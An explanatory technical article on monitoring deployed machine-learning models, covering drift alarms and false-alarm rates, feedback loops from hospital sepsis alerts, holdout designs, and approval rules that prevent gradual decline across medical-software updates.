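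Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether their monitor would ignore harmless shifts by training a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then giving it distorted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them visibly changed the images but did not consistently raise the error rate by ten points, the limit they had set. Moving and slightly warping the digits did, though this is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. A monitor that checked only the images could have raised an alarm in all three cases.

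The method needs true labels for at least some cases, and it takes time to detect a change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method with a longer expected delay when the rise in loss is smaller. Zhang and colleagues reduce the need for true labels by using a second model's provisional labels and correcting its bias with a few true ones. They tested this on a small language model that received harder questions from step 200, with one labeled and fifteen unlabeled questions per step. The average risk passed the limit at step 280. Their alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the method that uses only true labels.

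### A hundred metrics at once

Most teams watch many metrics. If a team tests each of a hundred unchanged metrics daily at the 5% level, it will get five false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.6%.

Even a single metric can produce mostly false alarms when real drift is rare. Suppose drift occurs on 1% of days and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 days there are 10 days with drift, of which the test detects 8, and 990 days without, of which about 50 raise an alarm. Only 8 of about 58 alarms, or 14%, are right. A stricter threshold improves that share but misses more. For a one-sided test of a normally distributed measurement, the figures are:

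| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 1,000 days | Drift days detected, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.5 | 8.0 | 14% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 5.6 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 73% |

The simplest correction for many metrics is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by their number. With a hundred metrics, each needs a p-value below 0.0005. Ba considers this too strict and recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

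p_(k) ≤ (k/K) α,

and flags that metric and all those before it. For a hundred metrics and α = 5%, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0014 and 0.0031, and no later one meets its limit, the procedure flags three metrics. Bonferroni's correction would flag one.

The guarantee applies to each day's batch of tests. On a day when nothing has drifted, any flag is false, and the chance of at least one is up to 5%. Over a year that can mean about 18 days with false alarms. If real drift occurs on only three or four days a year, most days with an alarm will then be days without drift. A team that wants most of its alarms to be right over the year needs a stricter α or a procedure that covers the sequence of days.

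### What engineers do with the alarms

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems. Many had put alerts on every input and every prediction. The false alarms caused fatigue, and people silenced alerts that might have revealed a real drop in performance. One engineer ignored about 90% of alerts and could remember only one in years that was critical. New staff at another company found their first shifts so bewildering that newcomers now start by shadowing a colleague.

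Meta had a similar experience, according to *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). It first encouraged engineers to set an alert for when the share of filled-in values for an input fell by more than 30%. This produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. The threshold mattered because an alarm could stop a retrained model from going into use, so too many alarms would leave old models in place, while too few would let through models trained on corrupted data.

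The researchers then built a system called GATE, which groups correlated inputs and raises an alarm when the groups' statistics look unusual compared with earlier days. They tested it on two Instagram systems with over 20,000 inputs each. With the threshold set to catch 90% of failures, the share of GATE's alarms that were correct averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. However, failures occurred on 17% to 59% of days, depending on the system and how failure was defined. Where failures are rarer, a larger share of GATE's alarms would be false.

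More recent work suggests that the problem persists but does not measure how common it is. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, some of whom complained of alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds. Only 34% answered the question about challenges. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated the method or tool in live use, so a team choosing a tool will rarely know how many false alarms to expect.

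### Matching the response to the alarm

A team can reduce the burden without discarding information by responding differently to weak and strong alarms. In interviews with Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, some engineers said they tagged problems by priority, and several said they kept an older or simpler model ready to take over.

A hospital could apply the same idea to MMC+. Cantelli's inequality gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The hospital might check the metadata within the week if the score rose above 4.4, and audit the software against fresh labels if it rose above 10. It would withdraw the software or restore an older version only if it measured a loss of accuracy. The drift score alone would not be a good enough reason, since some findings became easier to detect after the alarm.

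The main objection to cutting alarms is that it also cuts the chance of catching a rare but serious change. In the table above, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces the share of drift days detected from 8 in 10 to fewer than 3 in 10. If a missed change is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the 5% rate is much better, provided that somebody investigates every alarm.

If engineers investigate only one alarm in ten, chosen at random, they find on average 0.8 of the 10 drift days with the noisy test, and the strict test would have been better. The two tests break even when engineers investigate about a third of alarms. Experienced engineers choose better than at random, which may be why those in the interview study preferred to filter alerts themselves. One company was developing a model to filter alerts based on how often engineers had acted on each type. Such a filter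 could hide a serious fault that looks like a common nuisance alert, so the team would need to inspect a random sample of the hidden alerts.

Another option is to keep sensitive alarms for the few metrics where a failure would do the most harm. If a team tests five of its hundred metrics at 5% and the other 95 at 0.1%, it can expect one false alarm about every three days instead of five a day, with no loss of power on the five. This works only if the team knows in advance where a serious change would appear.

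## Hospital risk alerts that change the outcomes they predict

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Many hospitals run a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis or general deterioration and alerts staff when the risk is high. Like X-ray software, these models drift when the patient population changes. They also cause drift, because staff act on the alerts, which can change the outcomes the models predict.

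The COVID-19 pandemic caused ordinary drift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert, a widely used Epic Systems product, in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts.

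*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* shows how quickly this could happen. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients set off an alert each day, and three weeks after, 21% did. The number of patients fell by 35%, which alone would have raised the share to 14%, but the number of daily alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363. It is unclear from these counts how many of the extra alerts were false, since severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis.

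### How a helpful alert can look faulty

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients a year, of whom 40% will deteriorate without early treatment. The model correctly gives them a risk of 40%. This is above the hospital's alert threshold of 30%, so staff treat them all, which halves their risk. By the end of the year, only 20% have deteriorated, and the model looks badly calibrated because the predicted risk is twice the observed rate.

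The hospital retrains the model on these records. The new version gives such patients a risk of 20%, which is below the alert line, so staff do not treat them early and 40% deteriorate again. Retraining every year produces a cycle:

| Year | Model in use | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | Retrained on year 1 | 20% | No | 400 |
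| 3 | Retrained on year 2 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | Retrained on year 3 | 20% | No | 400 |

With the original model, 200 patients would deteriorate every year. With yearly retraining, an average of 300 would deteriorate each year, although each new version fits the latest records perfectly. After a year with alerts, the records reflect patients' risk with treatment, but the hospital needs to know their risk without it.

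A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) mentions patients who may die because they receive palliative instead of curative care. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the patient dies because doctors stop curative treatment, the prediction will look correct, and a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will not detect the error.

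### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of such loops. It defines a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts that redirect drivers are performative, and a similar loop arises when a chatbot's makers train it on user ratings.

Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that result from using it:

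PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ).

Retraining fits each new version to the data that resulted from the last one:

θ_{k+1} = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_k).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data collected while it is in use produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data distribution D(θ) changes only a little when θ does. The hospital's alert line violates the last condition, because a prediction of 30.1% leads to a deterioration rate of 20%, while a prediction of 29.9% leads to one of 40%. No prediction matches the rate it leads to, so retraining alternates forever between predictions of 20% and 40%.

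Now suppose that staff treat a share of the patients equal to the predicted risk r. The share who deteriorate is 0.40 − 0.20r. Starting from a prediction of 40%, retraining gives 32%, then 33.6%, and soon settles at a third. This model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but staff treat only a third of the patients, and 333 deteriorate instead of the 200 who would if everyone were treated. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, also object to stability as a goal for this reason.

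Minimizing performative risk does not solve this, because performative risk measures prediction error, not harm to patients. With squared-error loss, the prediction with the lowest performative risk in this example is 35.7%. That is slightly too high, but it leads staff to treat a few more patients, which makes deterioration rarer and therefore easier to predict.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) calls the theory's restrictions on how strongly a model may influence the data "patently false in practice". It studies how many deployments it takes to find a stable mixture, in which one of several models is chosen at random. In the alert-line example, a hospital could alert staff to a random half of the patients. Then 30% would deteriorate, matching a prediction exactly at the line, but 100 more patients would deteriorate than if staff treated everyone.

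### Why a frozen model no longer separates the causes

Splitting a change in performance into parts due to the model and the world relies on running a frozen copy of the old model on today's cases. In year 2 of the example, the retrained model is in use and predicts 20%, but 40% of patients deteriorate. The frozen original, running silently alongside it, predicts 40% and so appears perfectly accurate. If the hospital brings the original back in year 3, it predicts 40% but only 20% deteriorate, and the retrained model, now running silently, appears perfectly accurate instead. A champion–challenger comparison, which tests the version in use against a possible replacement, would favor the replacement every time.

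This happens because the original model runs silently and does not guide anyone's care. Let L_t(a, b) be the loss of model b at time t on patients whose care is guided by model a. The split requires L_t(f_0, f_0), the loss the original model f_0 would have if staff were acting on its alerts at time t. The silent run measures L_t(f_t, f_0), its loss on patients whose care is guided by the new model f_t. Any measured change in the original model's performance since approval therefore combines changes in the patients with the effects of the new model's alerts.

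Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map from models to data distributions stays fixed over time. In a hospital, changes in the environment can alter this map, so the data at time t come from D_t(θ_t), which depends on both the environment and the model at that time. If the deterioration rate falls from 40% to 20%, the alert may be working or the patients may have become healthier, and the hospital cannot determine which from predictions and outcomes alone.

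### How large the effect might be

Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues simulated the problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results:

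| What the simulated hospital does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then creates a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so a loss of specificity means more false alarms. A likely reason for the loss is that treatment saves some very ill patients, so the records contain survivors who looked just like the patients who died. A model trained on those records has more trouble telling the two groups apart.

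The results for two models mean that a hospital cannot protect a model just by leaving it unchanged, because another model may alter the care of the same patients. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. Because the researchers simulated the response to the predictions, their figures show that the effect can be large but don't measure its size in any actual hospital.

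Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, published in 2026, replayed emergency-department data from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC was 0.875 for a model that was never retrained and 0.893 for one retrained every six months. But nobody had acted on the model's predictions, so they couldn't have affected the data used to retrain it. A hospital that tests its retraining plan on records from before deployment will likewise measure the benefits of retraining without the effects of acting on the model's predictions. Vaid's team recommends simulating the updating strategy at each hospital before using a model there.

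### A random group without alerts

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares this with a clinical trial. The hospital can compute risk scores for the group silently, so that it knows who would have set off an alert. Here are some possible results among the high-risk patients:

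| | Deteriorate without alerts | Deteriorate with alerts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 20% | The alert halves the risk |
| Later year, case A | 50% | 25% | Patients are sicker, and the alert works as before |
| Later year, case B | 40% | 30% | Patients have not changed, but the alert has lost half its effect |

The no-alert group also provides suitable data for retraining, but its patients lose the benefit of the alert. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the deterioration rate from 40% to 50% between two years, the hospital would need about 390 high-risk patients in the no-alert group each year. If early treatment would have halved their risk, about 78 more of them would deteriorate in the first year than if they had received alerts. Several hospitals could pool their data so that each needs fewer no-alert patients, but a change at only one of them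 would then be harder to detect.

The ethical objection is that the hospital knowingly withholds something it believes will help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, whereas a holdout set limits the harm to its own members. They express the tradeoff as

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n cases. A larger group makes the next score better but leaves more people without one.

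They apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they calculate that the best holdout set has 10,271 women, or 2.6%. Their figures imply about 17 to 32 extra cases among these women. Among the others, they imply about 630 to 1,230 fewer cases than if nobody had a score. The ranges reflect the two values they give for k₁. Their formula also uses a 63% reduction in risk from aspirin, although they state the reduction as 37%. If 37% is right, these case numbers are too high, but the ratio between the two groups would be similar.

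This is a good argument for a large program in which each person gives up little. It is weaker for sepsis in a single hospital, where the holdout group must include a large share of the high-risk patients and someone could die because an alert was withheld. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout set is impossible where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. The objection to a holdout set is also weaker if nobody knows whether the alert helps, since the holdout group is then the way to find out.

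Staff can spoil the comparison by learning which patients tend to set off alerts and treating similar patients in the no-alert group. Assigning each doctor or ward to only one group makes this less likely, but adds uncertainty because doctors and wards differ.

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test to run before training a model. It assigns predictions to cases at random and checks whether the outcomes differ. If the outcome rates are a₀ and a₁ after the two predictions, their estimate of the minimum number of cases per group at the 5% significance level is

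N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²].

The formula gives 41 cases for rates of 40% and 20%, and about 5,300 for rates of 2% and 1.5%. At these sizes the test detects the effect only about half the time, because the expected result falls at the cutoff for significance. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many cases. In a hospital, the test would also mean giving doctors random warnings, which is harder to justify than withholding real ones. The simple version of the test assumes that predictions affect everyone equally, so it could miss an alert that helps some patients and harms others.

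### Learning from patients whom staff did not treat

A hospital that gives everyone alerts can still look at patients whose care did not change. The difficulty is that staff choose whom to treat. Suppose the 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 40% consist of two groups:

| Group | Patients | Risk if untreated | Share treated | Number untreated | Untreated patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
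| Look very ill | 600 | 50% | 90% | 60 | 30 |
| Look less ill | 400 | 25% | 50% | 200 | 50 |

Of the 260 untreated patients, 80 (31%) deteriorate. The model appears to overestimate the risk, although its prediction of 40% is correct for the whole group. If staff start to treat 95% of the very ill patients, the rate among untreated patients falls to 28%, even though neither the patients nor the model has changed.

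Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give two conditions, either of which is enough to make monitoring untreated patients valid. The first is that the records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome. The hospital can then monitor each row of the table separately, and the rates of 50% and 25% are correct. The second is that the bias stays constant over time. Here the untreated rate is 9 points too low, but a real increase will still show up if that gap stays the same.

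Both conditions can fail, because a doctor may notice something that isn't in the records, and trust in an alert changes with experience. In the researchers' simulations, heavy reliance on the model greatly delayed detection when the risk had risen most among the highest-risk patients. Staff treated nearly all of these patients, so few remained in the monitored data. When the change also affected low-risk patients, reliance made little difference.

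The same researchers tried their monitor on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. With the false-alarm probability set at 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The researchers list new medication practices, a different mix of patients and the effects of COVID-19 as possible reasons. The data were retrospective and the model had not guided care, so this tested whether the monitor could detect drift in the environment, but not whether it could separate that drift from the model's own effects.

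Another approach is to record treatments and reweight the patients. If p_i is the probability that patient i receives treatment, each untreated patient counts as 1/(1 − p_i) patients. The estimated risk without treatment is

(1/n) × the sum of 1/(1 − p_i) over untreated patients who deteriorate.

In the table, a very ill untreated patient counts ten times and a less ill one twice. This gives (30 × 10 + 50 × 2)/1,000 = 40%, the correct figure. The estimate has more random variation, however, because the 260 untreated patients provide only about as much information as 147 equally weighted ones. If staff treat every very ill patient, there are no untreated very ill patients to reweight, and this is more likely when the model is more accurate and trusted.

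Recording treatments is also hard. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues describe a sepsis system called TREWS that led doctors to order the first antibiotics sooner and more often. A record of only whether patients were treated would miss the benefit of earlier treatment. The hospital would have to log when staff saw each alert and what they did next, and even then it could not be sure what they would have done without the alert.

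*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several monitors for a model that predicts unplanned return to the hospital within 30 days. In the simulations, doctors could respond to a prediction by scheduling a follow-up appointment. Risk rose suddenly at patient 500, and the size of the rise and the group of patients affected varied across 12 settings. A naive monitor, which ignored the effect of the appointments, was sometimes the fastest to detect the change and sometimes among the slowest. It was fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because deploying the model had already lowered the share of flagged patients who returned. Its speed is therefore not a reliable sign of quality.

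The best monitor checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any chosen group of patients, given the treatment they received. It needs no weights, but unless the hospital randomizes treatment, it assumes that the records contain the doctors' reasons for their treatment decisions. Randomization sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because randomization reduced the number of such patients.

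Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject using untreated patients as a natural holdout set. They argue that medical decisions are too complex for records to show how much a score influenced them. Feng and colleagues' methods are reasonable where an alert leads to one clear decision and the reasons for it are recorded. The objection is strong for sepsis, where doctors weigh many signs at the bedside, and a small randomized group would be a valuable check on the adjusted figures.

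### Introducing alerts ward by ward

A hospital that is about to install an alert can start it on different wards at different times, in random order. The wards still waiting show how patients are changing without the alert. If the deterioration rate rises from 40% to 50% on those wards and falls from 40% to 25% on wards with the alert, the environment has added 10 percentage points and the alert has removed 25.

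This may be easier to accept than a permanent no-alert group because every ward eventually gets the alert, and a hospital can rarely train all its staff at once. But patients on the last wards wait longer for an alert that may help them. Wards also differ, and a handful of them provide much less independent evidence than thousands of individually randomized patients. If an outbreak fills one ward with COVID-19 patients, for example, the comparison may reflect the outbreak more than the alert.

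Randomized trials are also slow. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, warns that they usually take at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. The definition of the outcome may also change. New international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, for example. A slow rollout has the same weakness, and it has no comparison group once the last ward starts using the alert.

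Each time the hospital updates the model, it can create a new comparison by keeping the old version on some randomly chosen wards for a while. Staff on those wards still act on the old model's alerts, so the hospital can measure L_t(f_0, f_0), which it cannot do with a silent run.

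## Successive updates to medical software and baseline creep

Fairly comparing two versions of a model still requires choosing which old version to compare the new one with. The choice matters most when a manufacturer updates its software often. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what happens when a fixed rule approves such updates automatically. They took the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a company can win approval by showing that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. If every trial compares the new drug with the last one that passed, approved drugs can get steadily worse. The risk is greater with software because a company can change it quickly and study the results so far before designing the next version.

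### Non-inferiority and two simple rules

A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that a new version is worse than the reference by more than a margin ε, the largest loss that the tester will accept. The new version passes only if the data make this hypothesis implausible, so an update with too little data fails. Drift monitoring places the burden of proof the other way, and a monitor with too little data raises no alarm.

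Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure, such as sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one. They consider two simple rules. Baseline compares each update with the first approved version, and Reset compares it with the version now in use.

Suppose that stroke-detection software starts with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%, the figures for ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. The margin is one point. Each of twelve updates gives up one point of sensitivity for half a point of specificity:

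| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the version before (Reset) | Compared with the first version (Baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 89% | | |
| Update 1 | 86% | 89.5% | 1 point lower, passes | 1 point lower, passes |
| Update 2 | 85% | 90% | 1 point lower, passes | 2 points lower, fails |
| Update 3 | 84% | 90.5% | 1 point lower, passes | 3 points lower, fails |
| Update 12 | 75% | 95% | 1 point lower, passes | 12 points lower, fails |

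Among 1,000 scans that include 50 strokes, the last version misses about six more strokes than the first and raises 57 fewer false alarms. A hospital might accept that trade, but under Reset nobody has to decide whether to accept it, because each test covers only one-twelfth of the change.

Comparing each update with the original baseline has a different fault. If good updates raise sensitivity to 92%, a later one can lower it to 86% and still pass, since 86% is within a point of the original 87%. Patients would then have software that is six points less sensitive than before that update.

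The example assumes that each version's performance is known exactly. In practice, an update that loses exactly the margin has only a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. Creep then comes from smaller losses or from repeated chance approvals of updates that lose the full margin. If a company proposes twelve updates that each lose exactly the margin, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 46%.

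A narrow margin also requires a lot of data. Suppose that two versions disagree on 5% of stroke patients and that the new version's true loss is half the margin. A test with an 80% chance of approving the new version needs about 490 stroke patients if the margin is five points and about 12,400 if it is one point.

### Comparing with every approved version

To prevent both faults, Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In effect, no measure may fall more than the margin below the highest level that any approved version has reached. In the stroke example, the drop to 85% is unacceptable compared with the first version, and the drop from 92% to 86% is unacceptable compared with the improved one.

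Their "bad approval count" is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 time steps. Their policy keeps this count below a limit α using alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Testing a proposed version uses a part of the budget equal to the chance of approving it wrongly, and that part becomes available again once the test has left the window. With α = 0.2 and 16 proposals in the window, an equal split allows each a 1.25% chance of wrong approval. If the window is infinite, the budget is never replenished, and eventually the policy can approve almost nothing.

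Comparing one proposal with many old versions normally requires a further correction for multiple tests. Gate-keeping avoids this by running the tests in a fixed order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stopping at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the test against the oldest version for which it is an unacceptable replacement. If that test has a 1.25% error rate, the chance of wrongly approving the update is at most 1.25%, however many other versions there are. The policy can repeat each test as new patients' data arrive, as long as the test's total error rate across all repetitions stays within 1.25%.

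This may be too strict for a company that keeps finding real improvements. The alternative uses "benchmarks", which are approved versions that have also passed a test for being better than the previous benchmark. The bad approval ratio is

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks),

with both counted in the same window. The bad benchmark ratio has the same denominator, but its numerator is the number of benchmarks that were not really better. The policy limits each ratio's expected numerator divided by its expected denominator. With α = 0.2 and four expected benchmarks in the window, it tolerates one expected bad approval instead of 0.2. The denominator leaves out ordinary approvals because a company could inflate their number by switching back and forth between two versions, each an acceptable replacement for the other.

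### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated each policy 50 times in several situations, with a margin of five points. The results for sensitivity were as follows, and those for specificity were similar:

| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse (final) | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve (final) | Retraining on growing data (average over time) | Large improvement every time (average over time) |
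|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Limit on bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Limit on bad approval and benchmark ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Reset lost about seven points when the proposals got steadily worse. When the proposals alternated, Reset did well, but Baseline approved about 42 updates and averaged 6.3 bad approvals in its worst window. The two policies with error limits avoided both failures. When the proposals were improving, their average sensitivity was about one and a half points lower than Reset's because they took longer to approve good updates.

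Caution has a much larger disadvantage when compared with approving every update. When the manufacturer only retrained on more data, immediate approval gave an average sensitivity almost ten points higher than either error-limiting policy. Patients would have had a worse model while the tests were running. The best policy therefore depends on how often real manufacturers propose harmful updates, which a simulation cannot measure.

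The error limits also assume a constant population, and these policies are most at risk when a population change alters which version is better. In one simulation, performance rose and fell in cycles, and every proposed version was worse on average than the current one. When all versions rose and fell together, the limit on bad approvals still held. When their cycles were out of step, a bad version could look better for a while, and the policy approved some of them. Average sensitivity was 68.7% in that case, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first version.

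The follow-up *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) deals with this problem. It allows the population to shift over time, including in response to the algorithm itself, as can happen with sepsis alerts.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their two policies for limiting errors cannot do so indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that the answer may be a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

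### When to move the reference

There is a good case for re-baselining often. Suppose a monitor tracks the share of scans a model flags, which was 10% in the reference data. It checks 1,000 scans a week and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If new scanners raise the normal share to 12% without making the model less accurate, the alarm will go off in about two weeks out of three. Staff will learn to ignore such alarms, as did the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed, and may then miss a real failure. An old reference can also become unusable, for instance if the first version of the software cannot read images from the new scanners.

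A team can use different references for different purposes. It can compare this week's scans with recent ones to detect sudden changes, and compare new versions of the software with old ones to detect a gradual loss of performance. Updating the set of recent scans then does not lower the standard that a new version has to meet.

The team that built an update benefits from a reference that is easier to meet, so someone else should approve any re-baselining. The evidence should include results from the team running the current and older versions on the same fresh cases with known outcomes. A drop in alarms is not evidence, because re-baselining reduces alarms whether or not the model works.

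The team should keep the first approved version, the best version so far and the last approved version runnable as references, with their cutoffs and image processing, because recorded scores can be misleading. If twelve equally good versions are tested on separate samples, each with a standard error of two points, the highest recorded score will be about 3.3 points too high on average. If later versions had to match that score, the team would reject good updates. Running the old and new versions on the same new patients avoids this problem.

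A one-point margin for each update could be combined with a two-point cap on the total decline from the first version. In the stroke example, this would allow 86% and 85% but not 84%. The same cap should apply to declines from the best version so far. Otherwise, a model that had reached 92% could fall to 85% over seven updates.

The cap works best when the current version and the frozen first version are compared on today's patients, because this separates the effect of the updates from the effect of harder cases. If cases have become harder, a version that beats the original may still be too inaccurate for safe use, so the policy also needs a fixed minimum level of performance that applies regardless of why performance fell.

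A team should not make new data the reference just because the model has been producing the same unexplained, unusual results for months. MMC+, a monitor for chest X-ray software, returned to normal after its developers replaced the reference, even though the software still detected enlarged hearts poorly. But teams cannot always find a cause, and an alarm that never stops is useless. A reasonable compromise is to add a temporary reference from the recent data, so that the monitor can detect further changes, while keeping the old reference and leaving the investigation open.

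In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested rules that combine several references. In one experiment, a model outlined brain tumors on scans and was scored from 0 to 1 on overlap with the correct outline. An update had to score at least 0.676, 0.05 below a fixed reference, and at least as high as the last released version. The released version's score had risen to 0.742 by the seventh update, so the system rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. All five would have passed a test with a margin of 0.05 against either the fixed reference or the previous update. However, the rule made no allowance for chance, so one lucky score could have blocked good updates afterward.

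The same researchers' sepsis experiment shows how easily a system can override a fixed reference. The system sent one candidate for clinical review because its sensitivity was 70.2%, more than the permitted 1.5 points below the reference of 72.3%. It then approved the next candidate, whose sensitivity was even lower, at 69.7%. The researchers had severely distorted the incoming data, and the version in use was failing on that data. They argue that such a failure strengthens the case for deploying the new version. That may be right in an emergency, but it relaxes the standard just when the team is least sure what is happening. An approval with an expiry date would be safer.

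Updating a model can also make other references out of date. Monitors that read a network's internal activations may need refitting, and so may other software that uses its outputs. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulatory think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set its alert thresholds after surgery. An update improves the risk scores for elderly patients but changes what a "high-risk" score means. The alert system may then perform worse even though it hasn't changed, so the hospital would have to test the two systems together.

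### Change control plans in the United States

A US law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer agree on updates with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued its current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, replacing a version from December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods and pass criteria for testing them, and their benefits and risks. According to the device-development company StarFish Medical, the risk assessment should compare the modified model with the original and consider the combined effect of all the changes.

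If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails the agreed criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorization before releasing it. The FDA expects to review most changes to the plan, so a manufacturer generally cannot loosen its criteria after seeing the results. The agency will consider plans for fully automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change the software. The guidance is not binding, but releasing a significant change outside the plan can break the law.

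Many manufacturers gain clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. Under section 360e–4 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can be the predicate. A company therefore cannot make a series of small updates and use the latest version as the predicate for its next device, unless the FDA has cleared that version in a later application. Re-baselining thus requires FDA review. The law does not cap the total change over a series of reviews, so creep remains possible if each review considers only the latest step.

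These plans are optional. In 2024, 28 of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an actual update under such a plan. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The company that makes it, IMVARIA, employs several of the researchers. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. They compared it with the originally authorized version on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease:

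| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

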